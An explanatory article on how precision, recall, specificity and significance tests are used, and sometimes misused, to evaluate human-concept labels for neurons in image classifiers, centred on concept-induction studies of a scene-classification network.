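# Precision and Recall in Labelling Neurons with Human Concepts

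## Scoring a neuron as a detector of a concept

Neuron labelling means naming a single unit inside a trained neural network after the inputs that make it respond. For example, a researcher may name a unit in an image classifier "crosswalk" if it responds strongly to pictures of pedestrian crossings. Neuron labelling is part of interpretability, the study of how trained networks arrive at their outputs. Researchers label units in image classifiers and, more recently, in language models.

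A neuron labelled "crossing" may fail to respond to some crossings, or it may respond to other things. It can make few errors of one kind and many of the other. Recall and precision, two measures from information retrieval, capture the first and second kinds of error respectively. Researchers agree on how to calculate these measures but not on their names, and some papers use "recall" for what others call "precision".

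### Neurons, activations and thresholds

A neural network turns an input into an output through layers of simple arithmetic. Each neuron takes numbers from the layer before it, multiplies them by weights set during training, adds them up and passes the sum through a simple function, which in many networks replaces negative sums with zero. The result is the neuron's activation, a single number that usually differs from one input to another. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (Yan, Oikarinen and Weng, 2025) defines a neuron as a function from inputs to activation values.

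The same method works for units other than neurons. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) allows any function of the input that returns one number, such as a weighted sum of several neurons. This includes the features of a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network trained to express a layer's activity as a combination of many learned parts, only a few of which are active at once.

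A neuron sometimes produces several values for one input, and researchers must choose how to reduce them to one number. In a convolutional network, which applies the same small filter at every position in an image, a unit produces a grid of values, and researchers usually keep the average or the maximum. A language model reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words), and a neuron has an activation at each one. *Psychological Concept Neurons* (2026) uses the activation at the last token of a sentence. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) uses the highest activation when a phrase spans several tokens. A neuron that responds only to the first word of a phrase would count as active under the maximum but might not under the last-token rule.

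An activation is a matter of degree, whereas "the neuron fires" is a yes or a no. A threshold turns one into the other, and papers set it differently:

- Huang and colleagues count any activation above zero as firing.
- Dalal, Rayan and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Neurosymbolic Understanding of Hidden Neuron Activations*, measure against the highest activation on record for the neuron, and compare thresholds of zero, 20%, 40% and 60% of that maximum.
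- Oikarinen and colleagues go by rank, so that, for example, the 5% of inputs with the highest activations count as firings and the rest do not.

The rank rule fixes the number of firings in advance. With 1,000 images and a 5% cut, a neuron fires 50 times whatever it responds to, so if 100 of the images show dogs, it can fire for at most half of them. Under any rule, raising the threshold can only remove firings, so it cannot increase the share of dog images that make the neuron fire, or the share of other images that do. *Psychological Concept Neurons* ranks sentences by activation and scores how near the top the sentences with the concept are, which requires no cut-off.

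### What the label "dog" claims

Yan and colleagues also treat the concept as a function, which takes an input and returns the probability that the concept is present. If people have annotated the images for the concept "dog", for example, the function returns 1 for images with a dog and 0 for images without one. Inputs that show the concept are target inputs, and all others are non-target inputs. Scoring a label then means comparing the neuron's values with the concept function's values on the same inputs.

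The concept column is not always reliable. Dalal and colleagues used Google image results for "cross_walk" as target inputs for a neuron with that label. Most of the images that failed to activate the neuron were computer-generated, unlike the network's training photographs, and one showed mostly sky, with only a sign to indicate a crossing. These misses may be due to the image collection rather than the neuron. Conversely, if a photograph marked as non-target for a dog neuron has a dog in the background, a correct activation is counted as an error.

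On the strictest reading, labelling a neuron "dog" means that it activates on "all and only" the inputs that fall under that concept, so it fires for every dog and for nothing else. Huang and colleagues set out to test this kind of claim. On a looser reading, the label means only that the neuron will probably fire when the network is shown a dog. This is much easier to satisfy, because even a neuron that fires for every image would qualify.

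Recall and precision measure only how well a neuron's firing matches its inputs, not what the neuron does for the network. A neuron could fire for every dog and nothing else, yet have no effect on the later layers. Huang and colleagues therefore test this separately by replacing a neuron's activation with the value it takes on a different input and checking whether the model's output changes as expected from the label.

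### The two-by-two table

Suppose a researcher has labelled a neuron "dog" and runs 1,000 photographs through the network, 100 of which show a dog. At the chosen threshold, the neuron fires for 90 of the dog photographs and for 180 of the other 900. Each photograph falls into one of four cells, depending on whether it shows a dog and whether the neuron fires.

| | Neuron fires | Neuron does not fire | Total |
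|---|---|---|---|
| Dog in the photograph | 90 (true positives) | 10 (false negatives, or misses) | 100 |
| No dog in the photograph | 180 (false positives) | 720 (true negatives) | 900 |
| Total | 270 | 730 | 1,000 |

Each rate is one cell divided by its row or column total. P(A | B) is the share of cases with B that also have A.

Recall is P(fires | concept), the share of target inputs for which the neuron fires. It uses only the top row. The false-positive rate is P(fires | no concept), the share of non-target inputs for which the neuron fires, and it uses only the second row. Specificity is one minus the false-positive rate. Precision is P(concept | fires), the share of the neuron's firings that fall on target inputs. It uses the first column, so it depends on both rows. The false discovery rate is one minus precision.

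| Rate | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Recall (hit rate, sensitivity) | 90 of 100 target inputs | 90% |
| False-positive rate | 180 of 900 non-target inputs | 20% |
| Specificity | 720 of 900 non-target inputs | 80% |
| Precision | 90 of 270 firings | 33% |
| False discovery rate | 180 of 270 firings | 67% |

In a set of 1,000 photographs, this neuron fires on nine in ten of those that show a dog, but a photograph it fires on probably does not show a dog. Reporting only the neuron's recall would leave out its low precision.

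How an experiment gathers its inputs determines which rates it can measure. A researcher who collects pictures of a concept and counts how many activate the neuron can measure recall. Dalal and colleagues did this for their "crosswalk" neuron, which 165 of 186 target images activated, a recall of 88.7%. A researcher who starts from the images that activate a neuron most strongly, and asks people whether they share a concept, is assessing precision among those images. Oikarinen and colleagues point to cost as a main reason crowdsourced studies look only at inputs that activate the neuron, since raters can then skip the far larger number that do not.

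### The pets neuron

Oikarinen and colleagues give a small example in which the correct label is known. The dataset has six animal photographs: a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The neuron fires only for the two dogs and the cat, so it is a detector of pets. The table gives the scores of four candidate labels under the definitions above.

| Candidate label | Target images | Target images that make the neuron fire | Recall | Precision | False-positive rate |
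|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.25 |
| cat | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.40 |
| pet | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| animal | 6 | 3 | 0.5 | 1 | undefined |

For "dog", recall is perfect because the neuron fires for both dog photographs. It also fires for the cat, so two of its three firings are correct and precision is two thirds. The false-positive rate is the fraction of photographs without a dog that make the neuron fire, which is one in four. For "animal", the false-positive rate is undefined because every photograph in the set shows an animal.

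A researcher who tested "dog" by showing the network dogs would see the neuron fire every time and would have no reason to reject the label. The same is true of "cat". Both labels are too narrow, yet their recall is perfect, as it is for "pet", and only "animal" scores lower. Precision doesn't rule out "animal" either, because that label is too broad but still scores as perfectly as "pet". Oikarinen and colleagues use the example to argue for scores that penalise both errors.

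Real neurons show both kinds of error. A polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one in the image classifier Inception v1 that responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. The label "cat face" would cover only half of that behaviour but could still have high recall. Oikarinen and colleagues describe the reverse case, a neuron that fires only for flying birds. If it is labelled just "bird", every firing is correct, but it misses perched birds.

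### Two opposite naming conventions

The table above differs from the one that Oikarinen and colleagues print, in which "dog" has a recall of 0.67 and a precision of 1. The photographs, neuron and counts are the same, but the column of numbers treated as the truth in one table is treated as the guess in the other.

In *Error-margin Analysis for Hidden Neuron Activation Labels*, Dalal, Rayan and Hitzler (2024) treat the neuron as a detector. The ground truth is whether the concept is in the image, and the neuron's firing is the prediction. This suits their purpose, which is to use activations to "read off" what the network has detected. They call recall the target label activation percentage (TLA) and the false-positive rate non-TLA. A label's error margin is its non-TLA at a stated threshold.

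Huang and colleagues treat the neuron's behaviour as the truth and its label as a prediction of that behaviour. In their tests, one neuron labelled "days of the week" failed to fire on "Thursday" but fired on "Philadelphia". They call the first a Type I error, because the label predicted a firing that did not happen, and the second a Type II error. If we treat the neuron as a detector of the concept instead, the first error is a miss and the second a false positive, which statisticians would usually call Type II and Type I respectively.

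Oikarinen and colleagues adopt the same view, which they call simulation, because they think an explanation should let a person anticipate which inputs activate the unit. They call the detector view classification and acknowledge that the choice between the two is arbitrary. Switching views leaves true positives and true negatives unchanged but swaps false positives with false negatives, and therefore precision with recall.

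Bricken and colleagues, who study sparse-autoencoder features in a small language model, use a third vocabulary. They call a feature specific to a context if the context is usually present when the feature is on, and sensitive to it if the feature is usually on when the context is present. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) keep both terms in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, which studies a much larger model, Claude 3 Sonnet. Specificity in these papers is precision in the detector sense. For example, one feature in the small model fires on Arabic script with a precision of 81%, meaning that 81% of the tokens on which it is active are Arabic.

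| Source | Name for P(fires given concept) | Name for P(concept given fires) |
|---|---|---|
| Dalal and colleagues | recall, TLA | precision |
| Yan and colleagues | recall | precision |
| Huang and colleagues | precision | recall |
| Oikarinen and colleagues | precision | recall |
| Bricken and colleagues | sensitivity | specificity |
| Templeton and colleagues | sensitivity | specificity |

The same three people wrote the papers in the second and fourth rows, both in the same year. Even within the later paper, Yan and colleagues write in one passage that an early study of scene-recognition networks by Zhou and colleagues used precision, and in another that it used recall. Precision is the right word under the formulas Yan and colleagues print, because Zhou and colleagues asked people whether a neuron's top-activating images shared a concept.

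The clash can make two papers seem to agree when each is asking for roughly the measurement that the other says is already common. Dalal and colleagues complain that existing work on neuron labels mostly measures recall, meaning that it shows a concept activates a neuron without checking what else does. Oikarinen and colleagues complain that most human studies measure only recall, but they mean that these studies check a neuron's strongest activations without asking how many examples of the concept it misses.

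From here on, recall means P(fires | concept) and precision means P(concept | fires), whatever word the original paper used. Huang and colleagues and Oikarinen and colleagues use the two names the other way round, so I have swapped them when reporting their figures. For instance, Huang and colleagues report an average precision of 0.64 and an average recall of 0.50 for a set of machine-written labels, which here become a recall of 0.64 and a precision of 0.50.

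### Specificity is not precision

One might naturally say that a good "dog" neuron fires for dogs and stays silent on everything else. The second half of that description is specificity, the share of non-target inputs for which the neuron does not fire. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026) uses the word this way when it warns that a high average activation on images of the labelled concept does not establish specificity, because the neuron may fire strongly for many other prompts. It is easy to confuse specificity with precision, as Dalal and colleagues do in their papers. They gloss low precision as "in other words, a high false-positives rate". Their 2026 paper explains precision for a "sky" neuron by asking how it behaves when an image shows only other things, such as a river or a skyscraper. The answer to that question is a false-positive rate, which comes from the second row of the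 table.

Specificity can rise while precision stays the same, as the pets neuron shows. If we add 100 photographs of furniture to the six animals and the neuron fires for none of them, the false-positive rate for the label "dog" drops from one in four to one in 104, so specificity rises from 75% to 99%. Precision stays at 0.67 because the neuron still fires for two dogs and one cat.

The gap can be far wider. Yan and colleagues simulated a rare concept and a neuron that fires for 5% of inputs. When the simulation is scaled to 10,000 inputs, the neuron fires for 9 of the 10 inputs that contain the concept and for 491 of the 9,990 others. Its recall is 90% and its specificity is 95%, and either figure alone would suggest a good detector. But only 9 of its 500 firings are correct, a precision of 1.8%.

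Published tables often report only the two row rates. *A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN* (2026) lists a neuron with the label "snowy_mountain", a TLA of 95% and a Non-TLA of 52.57%. The neuron fires for nearly all the snowy mountains in the test and for about half of the other images. The share of its firings that are for snowy mountains also depends on the base rate, which is how common snowy mountains are among the images the network receives.

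## How labels are proposed and confirmed by recall

Dalal and colleagues label neurons in two stages. They first search for a concept that fits the images a neuron responds to, and then test that concept on new images. Under their rule, the label "snowy_mountain" counts as confirmed because the neuron fires for at least 80% of snowy-mountain pictures. They don't consider its response to other pictures when confirming the label.

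Their network sorts photographs into ten types of scene, including bedrooms, kitchens, highways and streets. They trained it on photographs from ADE20K, a public collection of more than 27,000 images in which people have marked and named the objects. They tried six network designs and kept ResNet50V2, which classified 86% of validation images correctly, while none of the others exceeded 54%.

The researchers label the 64 neurons in the network's last hidden layer. Neurons late in a network tend to respond to things that people have words for, such as faces or roads, while early ones respond to lines, textures and colours. The researchers use the object names in ADE20K only to find labels, not to train the classifier.

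### Proposing labels by concept induction

Concept induction is a method from formal logic. It takes a set of positive examples, a set of negative examples and a body of background knowledge, and looks for a description that fits all the positive examples and none of the negative ones. Dalal and colleagues apply it to one neuron at a time:

1. They run 1,370 ADE20K images through the network and record the neuron's activation for each. Fourteen of the 64 neurons never fire, which leaves 50 to label.
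2. They find the neuron's highest activation. Images that reach at least 80% of it form the positive set, and images at 20% or less form the negative set. They drop the images in between.
3. They link the object names in each image to a hierarchy of about 2 million classes derived from Wikipedia. The names must match exactly. Dalal, Rayan and colleagues (2024), in *On the Value of Labeled Data and Symbolic Methods*, an earlier version of the study, give the example of an image whose annotated "door" links to the class "door".
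4. A program called ECII searches the hierarchy for a class, or a combination of classes, that separates the positive images from the negative ones.
5. A perfect separation may not exist, so ECII ranks approximate answers by a score called coverage. The top answer becomes the neuron's target label.

Coverage is the share of images that a description puts on the correct side:

coverage = (positive images that fit + negative images that do not fit) ÷ (all positive and negative images)

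For neuron 1, the "crosswalk" neuron from the previous section, the top answer is "cross_walk", with a coverage of 0.994. The third-ranked answer, "bushes, bush", has a coverage of 0.993. But on new pictures, the neuron fires for 88.7% of the crosswalk pictures and 48.1% of the bush pictures. All 50 winning labels have a coverage between 0.961 and 1.000. One of them, "paper_towels, jar", has a coverage of 0.999, but its neuron fired for none of the 87 new pictures that the researchers collected for it.

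Coverage can be this high for poor labels because the negative images outnumber the positive ones. Suppose a neuron has 20 positive and 980 negative images. A label that fits no image would score 0.980. One that fits 12 of the positive images and no negative ones would score 0.992. One that fits all 20 positive images and also 30 negative ones would score only 0.970. In a set like this, a label that is too narrow scores higher than one that is slightly too broad. That may be one reason 33 of the 50 labels combine two classes, as in "footboard, chain", which fits only images containing both objects.

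### CLIP-Dissect and GPT-4 as labellers

Dalal and colleagues labelled the same neurons with two other methods. CLIP-Dissect relies on CLIP, a model trained to place images and texts in a shared space, so that a picture lies close to a description of it. The candidate labels are the 20,000 most common English words. CLIP scores how well each word matches each image, and CLIP-Dissect gives a neuron the word whose scores across the images are most similar to the neuron's activations. The method needs no object annotations, but it produced only 22 different labels for the whole layer and labelled seven neurons "restaurants".

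The researchers gave GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, the names of the objects in a neuron's positive images and in a sample of its negative images, but not the images themselves. They asked for the top three classes of objects or general scenarios that the positive images had and the negative ones lacked, and kept one answer per neuron. Because the prompt allowed whole scenarios, many answers were broad, such as "Kitchen" or "Urban Street Scene".

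### The 80% rule

At this point each label is only a hypothesis. To test it, Dalal and colleagues enter it into Google's image search and download the results. For a two-part label they search for both terms. They set aside a fifth of the pictures for a later significance test and run the rest through the network. If at least 80% of these pictures activate the neuron, they call the label confirmed, "regardless of how much or how often it activates for non-target images". They describe the 80% figure as somewhat arbitrary.

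Neuron 1 had a recall of 88.7% on 186 pictures, which confirmed the label "cross_walk". It also fired for 43 of the 47 pictures that the researchers had set aside, so its recall was similar on pictures that had no influence on the decision.

| Method | Neurons labelled | Neurons confirmed | Distinct confirmed labels | Label for neuron 1 | Recall for neuron 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept induction | 50 | 20 | 19 | cross_walk | 88.7% |
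| CLIP-Dissect | 48 | 8 | 5 | restaurants | 32.1% |
| GPT-4 | 50 | 27 | 14 | Street Scene | 92.1% |

The test rejected 30 of the 50 concept-induction labels, and it rejected "restaurants" for all seven neurons given that label. But the counts are a weak basis for ranking the three methods. GPT-4 has the most confirmed neurons, but 13 of its 27 confirmed labels are names of the network's own output categories, such as "Bedroom" and "Living Room". Dalal and colleagues prefer concept induction partly because it yields a larger number of distinct labels, which does not necessarily make the labels more accurate.

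### What counts as activating a neuron

The published tables are ambiguous about how strongly a picture must activate the neuron to count towards the 80%. Their captions give recall as the percentage of images activating the neuron "above 80% of its maximum activation". This wording first appeared in *Understanding CNN Hidden Neuron Activations Using Structured Background Knowledge and Deductive Reasoning* (2023), and Dalal and colleagues repeated it in 2024 for the pictures they had set aside. On this reading, most crosswalk pictures would activate neuron 1 at close to its highest recorded level.

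However, the 2026 paper repeats most of these figures in its error-margin table, where the column heading is activation above zero. Both places list neuron 43, labelled "central_reservation" (the strip between the two sides of a highway), as firing for 95.541% of target pictures and 84.973% of the others. The error-margin table also shows that only 2.9% of the non-target pictures take the neuron above 60% of its maximum, so 84.973% of them cannot take it above 80%, and the captions must be wrong.

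The median activations also support the above-zero reading. If a picture counts whenever the activation is above zero, the median should be zero for neurons that fire for fewer than half of the pictures and positive for those that fire for more than half. The non-target medians of all 20 neurons confirmed by concept induction fit this pattern. The captions' reading, in which a picture counts only when the activation is above 80% of the neuron's maximum, is contradicted by neuron 8, labelled "shower_stall, cistern". This neuron fires for 54.4% of non-target pictures, with a median activation of 0.32. If all those firings were above 80% of its maximum, the maximum could be no higher than 0.4, but its activations for target pictures average 5.26.

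Step 2 of the search uses the 80%-of-maximum threshold to select the positive images, and the threshold may have been copied into the captions by mistake. A confirmed label therefore means that at least 80% of the target pictures produce some activation, however weak, which is a much easier test than the captions imply. The researchers thus derive labels from the images that excite a neuron most, but count faint responses when testing the labels. The error-margin table gives single-neuron recall only at the zero threshold, so it does not show how many crosswalk pictures excite neuron 1 strongly.

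### Why labels that are too narrow pass

As the pets neuron showed, a label can be too narrow and still have high recall. A narrower label can even pass when the broader one fails. Suppose a neuron fires for 70% of street photographs, so "street" fails the 80% rule. A third of the street photographs show a crossing, and the neuron fires for 90% of those and 60% of the rest. The label "crosswalk" then passes, although most of the street photographs that make the neuron fire show no crossing.

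For any category, recall over the whole is a weighted average of the recall over its parts, so at least one part must score as high as the whole. Someone searching for high recall can therefore keep narrowing a label without lowering its score. The harm from narrowing appears only among non-target inputs. Street photographs without a crossing that activate the neuron are true positives for "street" but false positives for "crosswalk", which the 80% rule does not count.

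Several neurons in the 2026 paper pass under more than one label, when the results of the three methods and the lower-ranked concept-induction labels are put together:

| Neuron | Labels that meet the 80% rule, with recall |
|---|---|
| 1 | cross_walk (88.7%), Street Scene (92.1%) |
| 3 | night_table (90.4%), dresser (95.3%), Bedroom (97.6%), pillow (98.2%) |
| 43 | Outdoor Urban Scene (91.4%), central_reservation (95.5%), mountain (99.4%), highways (100%) |

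Night tables, dressers and pillows are all found in bedrooms. If neuron 3 responds to bedrooms in general, each of the three labels could pass only because pictures of the object often show the room around it. The rule does not separate a neuron that detects pillows from one that detects bedrooms. Separating the two would require showing the network bedrooms without pillows and pillows outside bedrooms.

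Neuron 43 has a different problem. It fires for most pictures of any kind, so almost any label would pass, even labels with as little in common as mountains and highways. Dalal and colleagues acknowledged this weakness in their 2024 error-margin paper.

### How studies from 2026 confirm labels

Later applications of concept induction give different weight to non-target inputs. *A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN*, published in March, keeps the 80% rule but applies the pipeline to a different network design, InceptionV3, and another collection of scene photographs, SUN2012. Of the 64 neurons, 32 meet the rule, including one labelled "crosswalk" with a recall of 81.3%. The study reports responses to non-target pictures but does not use them to confirm labels. A separate significance test comparing target with non-target pictures supports 29 of the 32.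 The median activations again show that the study counts any response above zero as firing.

For SUN2012, 32 neurons met the rule, including six that share the label "snowy_mountain", and they have 24 distinct labels. For ADE20K, 20 neurons met it, with 19 distinct labels. The study reports an increase from 19 to 32, which compares the number of labels for ADE20K with the number of neurons for SUN2012. Some of the confirmed labels were borderline. Five of the 32 neurons scored between 80% and 85% at first, then fell below 80% on the 20 or so pictures per label that the researchers had set aside. The neuron for "bedroom, duvet" dropped from 85% to 65%. Part of the drop may be chance, because each picture changes the result by about five percentage points.

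In August 2026, *Do CNNs Internally Represent Real and Fake Images Differently?* (Sen Sarma, Hitzler and Vasserman) made the comparison with non-target pictures part of the rule. A label now needs a recall of at least 80% and significantly stronger activations for target pictures than for others. In the retrained SUN2012 network, 25 neurons met the recall requirement, and all but one, labelled "skyscraper", also passed the significance test. The rule still sets no limit on how often a neuron may fire for other things.

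The agricultural study from November drops the recall rule. In *Understanding Contextual Bias in Agricultural CNNs Through Hidden-Neuron Concept Induction*, Dalal, Das and Akkamahadevi (2026) examined plant-image classifiers that can often predict the right category from a small patch of background, to learn which visual properties of those patches the neurons respond to. Their concepts are therefore ranges of measured values, such as edge strength or texture coarseness, rather than objects like "pillow". They form positive and negative sets from each neuron's activations much as before, but use only 70% of the patches to find a concept.

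They then divide the remaining patches into those that fit the concept and those that do not, and compare the neuron's activations in the two groups. A concept must pass a significance test and reach a Cliff's delta of at least 0.33. Cliff's delta is the probability that a random patch that fits the concept has a higher activation than a random patch that does not, minus the probability of the reverse. If there are no ties, a value of 0.33 means that the patch that fits the concept has the higher activation about two times in three.

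Of the 48,013 testable pairs of neuron and concept, 13,164 (27.4%) met both requirements. Adding up the results for each dataset shows that 22,332 pairs passed the significance test, so about four in ten of those differences were too small to meet the second requirement. This comparison is stricter than significance alone, but it doesn't measure a label's recall or precision. A neuron can be more active for one group on average and still respond to much of the other group.

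In *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (March 2026), Ji, Hu and colleagues return to recall but measure it on artificial images. They first select neurons whose strongest activations are much higher than their typical ones. They group each neuron's top-activating images by similarity and use CLIP to propose concepts for each group. Then they use an image generator to make pictures of each concept and calculate the activation rate, which is the share of those pictures that make the neuron fire.

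In one example, a neuron's top-activating images suggested two concepts, "Curly Dense Coat" and "Small Round Beards". The activation rate was 0.98 for the first and 0.26 for the second, so the researchers treated the second as probably wrong.

The verification step uses only target images. Its threshold is much higher than the 80% rule, since a picture counts only if its activation would rank in the top 1% of activations on the original dataset. A neuron that responds weakly to everything, such as neuron 43, would fail under almost any label. But the activation rate does not show what else is in that top 1%, and it does not prevent narrow labels. If a neuron responds to curly coats in general, the label "poodle" would probably also pass.

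For a ResNet-50 network, the method's average activation rate is 86.3%, compared with 57.9% for labels from CLIP-Dissect. However, Ji and colleagues use a verification step to discard concepts that score below the initial average, then recalculate the average for the rest. Without this step the rate is 72.9%, so nearly half of the lead comes from removing concepts that scored low on the same measure.

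Generated pictures may also lower the activation rate and so make a correct label look wrong. When Sen Sarma and colleagues paired real photographs with generated ones containing the same objects, neurons with a matching label were more active for the real photograph in 66% to 74% of the comparisons, depending on how they generated the images. Ji and colleagues saw a related effect. The average activation rate was 75.5% for a network trained on satellite images, which look very different from the generator's pictures, compared with 84.4% for one trained on ordinary scenes.

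## How often a labelled neuron fires for other concepts

The 80% rule counts only pictures of the labelled concept, but Dalal and colleagues also ran each neuron on its non-target images, the pictures they had collected for the other labels. Neuron 1, labelled "cross_walk", fires for 28.9% of its non-target images. Neuron 43, labelled "central_reservation", fires for 85.0% of its non-target images and 95.5% of the pictures of central reservations.

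### Responses to the other labels' pictures

The pictures that wrongly activate neuron 1 include central reservations, roads with cars, and fire hydrants. Dalal and colleagues suggest that the neuron may respond to other parts of a road. Several of these pictures also show bushes or other plants, which fits the neuron's third-ranked label, "bushes, bush".

Neuron 1 is one of the more selective confirmed neurons. Of the 20 confirmed neurons, 13 fire for more than half of their non-target pictures. The median false-positive rate is about 60%, and the lowest is 16.4%, for neuron 41. The table compares four confirmed labels with two that failed the 80% rule. As before, any activation above zero counts as firing.

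| Neuron | Label | Confirmed | Recall | False-positive rate | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 41 | open_fireplace, coffee_table | yes | 88.5% | 16.4% | 72.1 |
| 1 | cross_walk | yes | 88.7% | 28.9% | 59.8 |
| 23 | fire_escape | no | 61.1% | 18.3% | 42.8 |
| 0 | building | yes | 89.0% | 72.3% | 16.7 |
| 43 | central_reservation | yes | 95.5% | 85.0% | 10.6 |
| 6 | dishcloth, toaster | no | 16.0% | 39.1% | −23.0 |

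The rule rejects neuron 23's label because the neuron doesn't fire for four in ten pictures of fire escapes. But its firing separates fire escapes from other pictures much better than neuron 43's firing separates central reservations. The rule does reject the worst labels. Of the 30 neurons whose labels it rejects, 11 fire more often for other pictures than for pictures of what the label names.

*Understanding CNN Hidden Neuron Activations Using Structured Background Knowledge and Deductive Reasoning* contrasts neuron 16, labelled "mountain, bushes", with neuron 29, labelled "lid, soap_dispenser". In the test pictures, each neuron fires for every picture that matches its label, but neuron 16 also fires for 25% of the other pictures and neuron 29 for 80%. The paper concludes that neuron 16's firing predicts mountains and bushes with relatively high certainty and that neuron 29's firing is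 a much weaker sign of its label. The comparison is sound, but the certainty also depends on how common mountains and bushes are.

### What the Mann-Whitney test measures

Dalal and colleagues validate the confirmed labels with a significance test on the fifth of the pictures that they set aside. They use the Mann-Whitney U test, which compares two groups by rank and does not assume that activations follow a bell curve. It works as follows:

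1. Take every possible pair of one target picture and one non-target picture.
2. Count the pairs in which the target picture produces the higher activation, with ties counting as half. This count is U.
3. Compare U with half the number of pairs, which is the expected count if the neuron responds to both groups alike.

With *m* target and *n* non-target pictures, and ignoring a correction for ties, the comparison is:

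z = (U − mn/2) ÷ √(mn(m + n + 1)/12)

A z-score far from zero gives a small p-value, which is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the two groups had the same distribution of activations.

Neuron 43 has a z-score of 5.94 (the paper prints it with a minus sign) and a p-value below 0.00001. Its median activation is 8.08 for the 40 pictures of central reservations and 3.60 for the others. The z-score implies that a random picture of a central reservation produces a higher activation than a random other picture about 78% of the time. This corresponds to a Cliff's delta of about 0.56, so neuron 43 would also meet the minimum of 0.33 in the agricultural study described earlier.

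A neuron can do well on the Mann-Whitney test and still have a false-positive rate of 85%, because the test only checks whether activations tend to be higher for target pictures than for others. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 5 for every target picture and 4 for every other picture. It gets the best possible result on the test, since the target picture has the higher activation in every pair. But it fires for every picture, so you can't tell from its firing whether a picture is a target.

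The p-value also depends on the number of pictures. Of the 20 concept-induction labels, only "building" for neuron 0 fails the test, with a z-score of 1.28 and a p-value of 0.0995. Its target pictures activate the neuron more strongly in about 56% of the pairs. With twice as many pictures and the same 56%, the z-score would be 1.81 and the label would pass, although the neuron would be no more selective.

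The number of validated labels depends partly on the significance threshold. Testing 20 labels at the 5% level, rather than just one, makes it more likely that at least one passes by chance. A common remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests, which gives a threshold of 0.0025 here. Neuron 18 ("slope", p = 0.0209) and neuron 49 ("footboard, chain", p = 0.0049) would then also fail, leaving 17 validated labels. Neuron 43 would still pass easily.

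Labels from the other two methods do just as well. All eight confirmed CLIP-Dissect labels pass, and Dalal and colleagues report that 25 of the 27 GPT-4 labels do. The 25 should probably be 26. They list neuron 31 as a failure with a p-value of 0.164, but its z-score of 2.4 corresponds to 0.0164, so the printed value appears to have lost a zero. The test is of little help in choosing between labels, because nearly every confirmed label passes it, including the label of a neuron that fires for 85% of other pictures.

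### Error margins at four thresholds

The false-positive rates above treat a faint response and a strong one alike. In 2024, Dalal and colleagues began to measure them at several activation levels and called the result a label's error margin. They included the analysis in their longer 2026 paper. The procedure has four steps:

1. Take the top three concept-induction labels for each neuron, rather than only the first.
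2. Run the neuron on Google pictures of the label and on Google pictures for other labels.
3. Calculate the share of non-target pictures that take the neuron above zero, and above 20%, 40% and 60% of its highest recorded activation.
4. Keep the labels with a recall above 80% at the zero threshold.

They also calculate margins for groups of neurons that must all fire together. The table gives four of the single-neuron results.

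| Label | Neuron | Recall, above 0 | False-positive rate, above 0 | Above 20% | Above 40% | Above 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| buffet | 62 | 83.6% | 32.7% | 12.4% | 3.7% | 0.8% |
| building | 0 | 89.0% | 72.3% | 39.6% | 12.0% | 2.3% |
| cross_walk | 1 | 88.8% | 28.2% | 6.8% | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| central_reservation | 43 | 95.5% | 85.0% | 58.0% | 19.7% | 2.9% |

Most false positives are weak. Even neuron 43 exceeds 60% of its maximum for only 2.9% of non-target pictures, and no single-neuron label in the full table has a rate above 5% at that threshold. A user could therefore treat only strong activations as detections.

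Whether raising the threshold is worthwhile depends on how many target pictures it also excludes. A high enough threshold eliminates any neuron's false positives but also misses every target. Dalal and colleagues give recall only at the zero threshold, and neither paper's appendices give it at the other three. The table therefore pairs recall based on every response, however faint, with false-positive rates based only on stronger ones. In the "cross_walk" row, neuron 1's 88.8% recall and 1.5% false-positive rate come from different thresholds, so they do not show that it achieves both at once.

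Other published figures give an upper limit on neuron 1's unreported recall. Its highest activation in the 2023 study is 10.90, so the 40% threshold is 4.36 if the later analysis used the same maximum. The crosswalk pictures that the researchers set aside have a median activation of 4.13, so at least half of them fall below the threshold. Raising the threshold from zero to 40% therefore cuts the false-positive rate from 28.2% to 1.5%, but also recall from about 90% to less than 50%.

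Dalal and colleagues overinterpret the margins. For "buffet", they write that an activation above 20% signals a buffet and that this detection is wrong in at most about 12.4% of cases. But the 12.4% is the share of non-buffet pictures that activate the neuron, not the share of its activations that are wrong.

### Checking the margins on annotated photographs

Dalal and colleagues measured the rates again on 1,050 randomly chosen photographs from ADE20K to check whether the margins measured on Google pictures also apply to other pictures. They hypothesised that the false-positive rates would be similar or lower.

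The researchers found ADE20K's object names too incomplete for this purpose. If a photograph shows a crossing that nobody has marked, a correct response from neuron 1 counts as a false positive, which makes the neuron look less selective than it is. They hired workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to fill the gaps. Five workers viewed each batch of 30 photographs and ticked every concept that applied from a list of 33. The researchers do not explain how they combined the answers when the five disagreed.

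That detail matters because ticking too many concepts creates the opposite error. The percentages for "cross_walk" are exact fractions of 787, so 787 photographs must have counted as non-target. If the analysis used all 1,050, the other 263 counted as crosswalks. A quarter of the sample seems high for photographs that include bathrooms and bedrooms. Some workers may have ticked "cross_walk" for ordinary streets, which would leave the non-target set without the photographs most likely to cause false positives.

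The table shows the rates for the Google pictures and then for ADE20K. It leaves out "building" because the ADE20K comparison for that label uses neurons 0 and 63 together instead of neuron 0 alone.

| Label | Above 0 | Above 20% | Above 40% | Above 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| buffet | 32.7% → 40.1% | 12.4% → 25.8% | 3.7% → 9.5% | 0.8% → 1.8% |
| cross_walk | 28.2% → 21.5% | 6.8% → 16.4% | 1.5% → 9.8% | 0.5% → 2.9% |
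| central_reservation | 85.0% → 44.9% | 58.0% → 34.3% | 19.7% → 14.9% | 2.9% → 3.8% |

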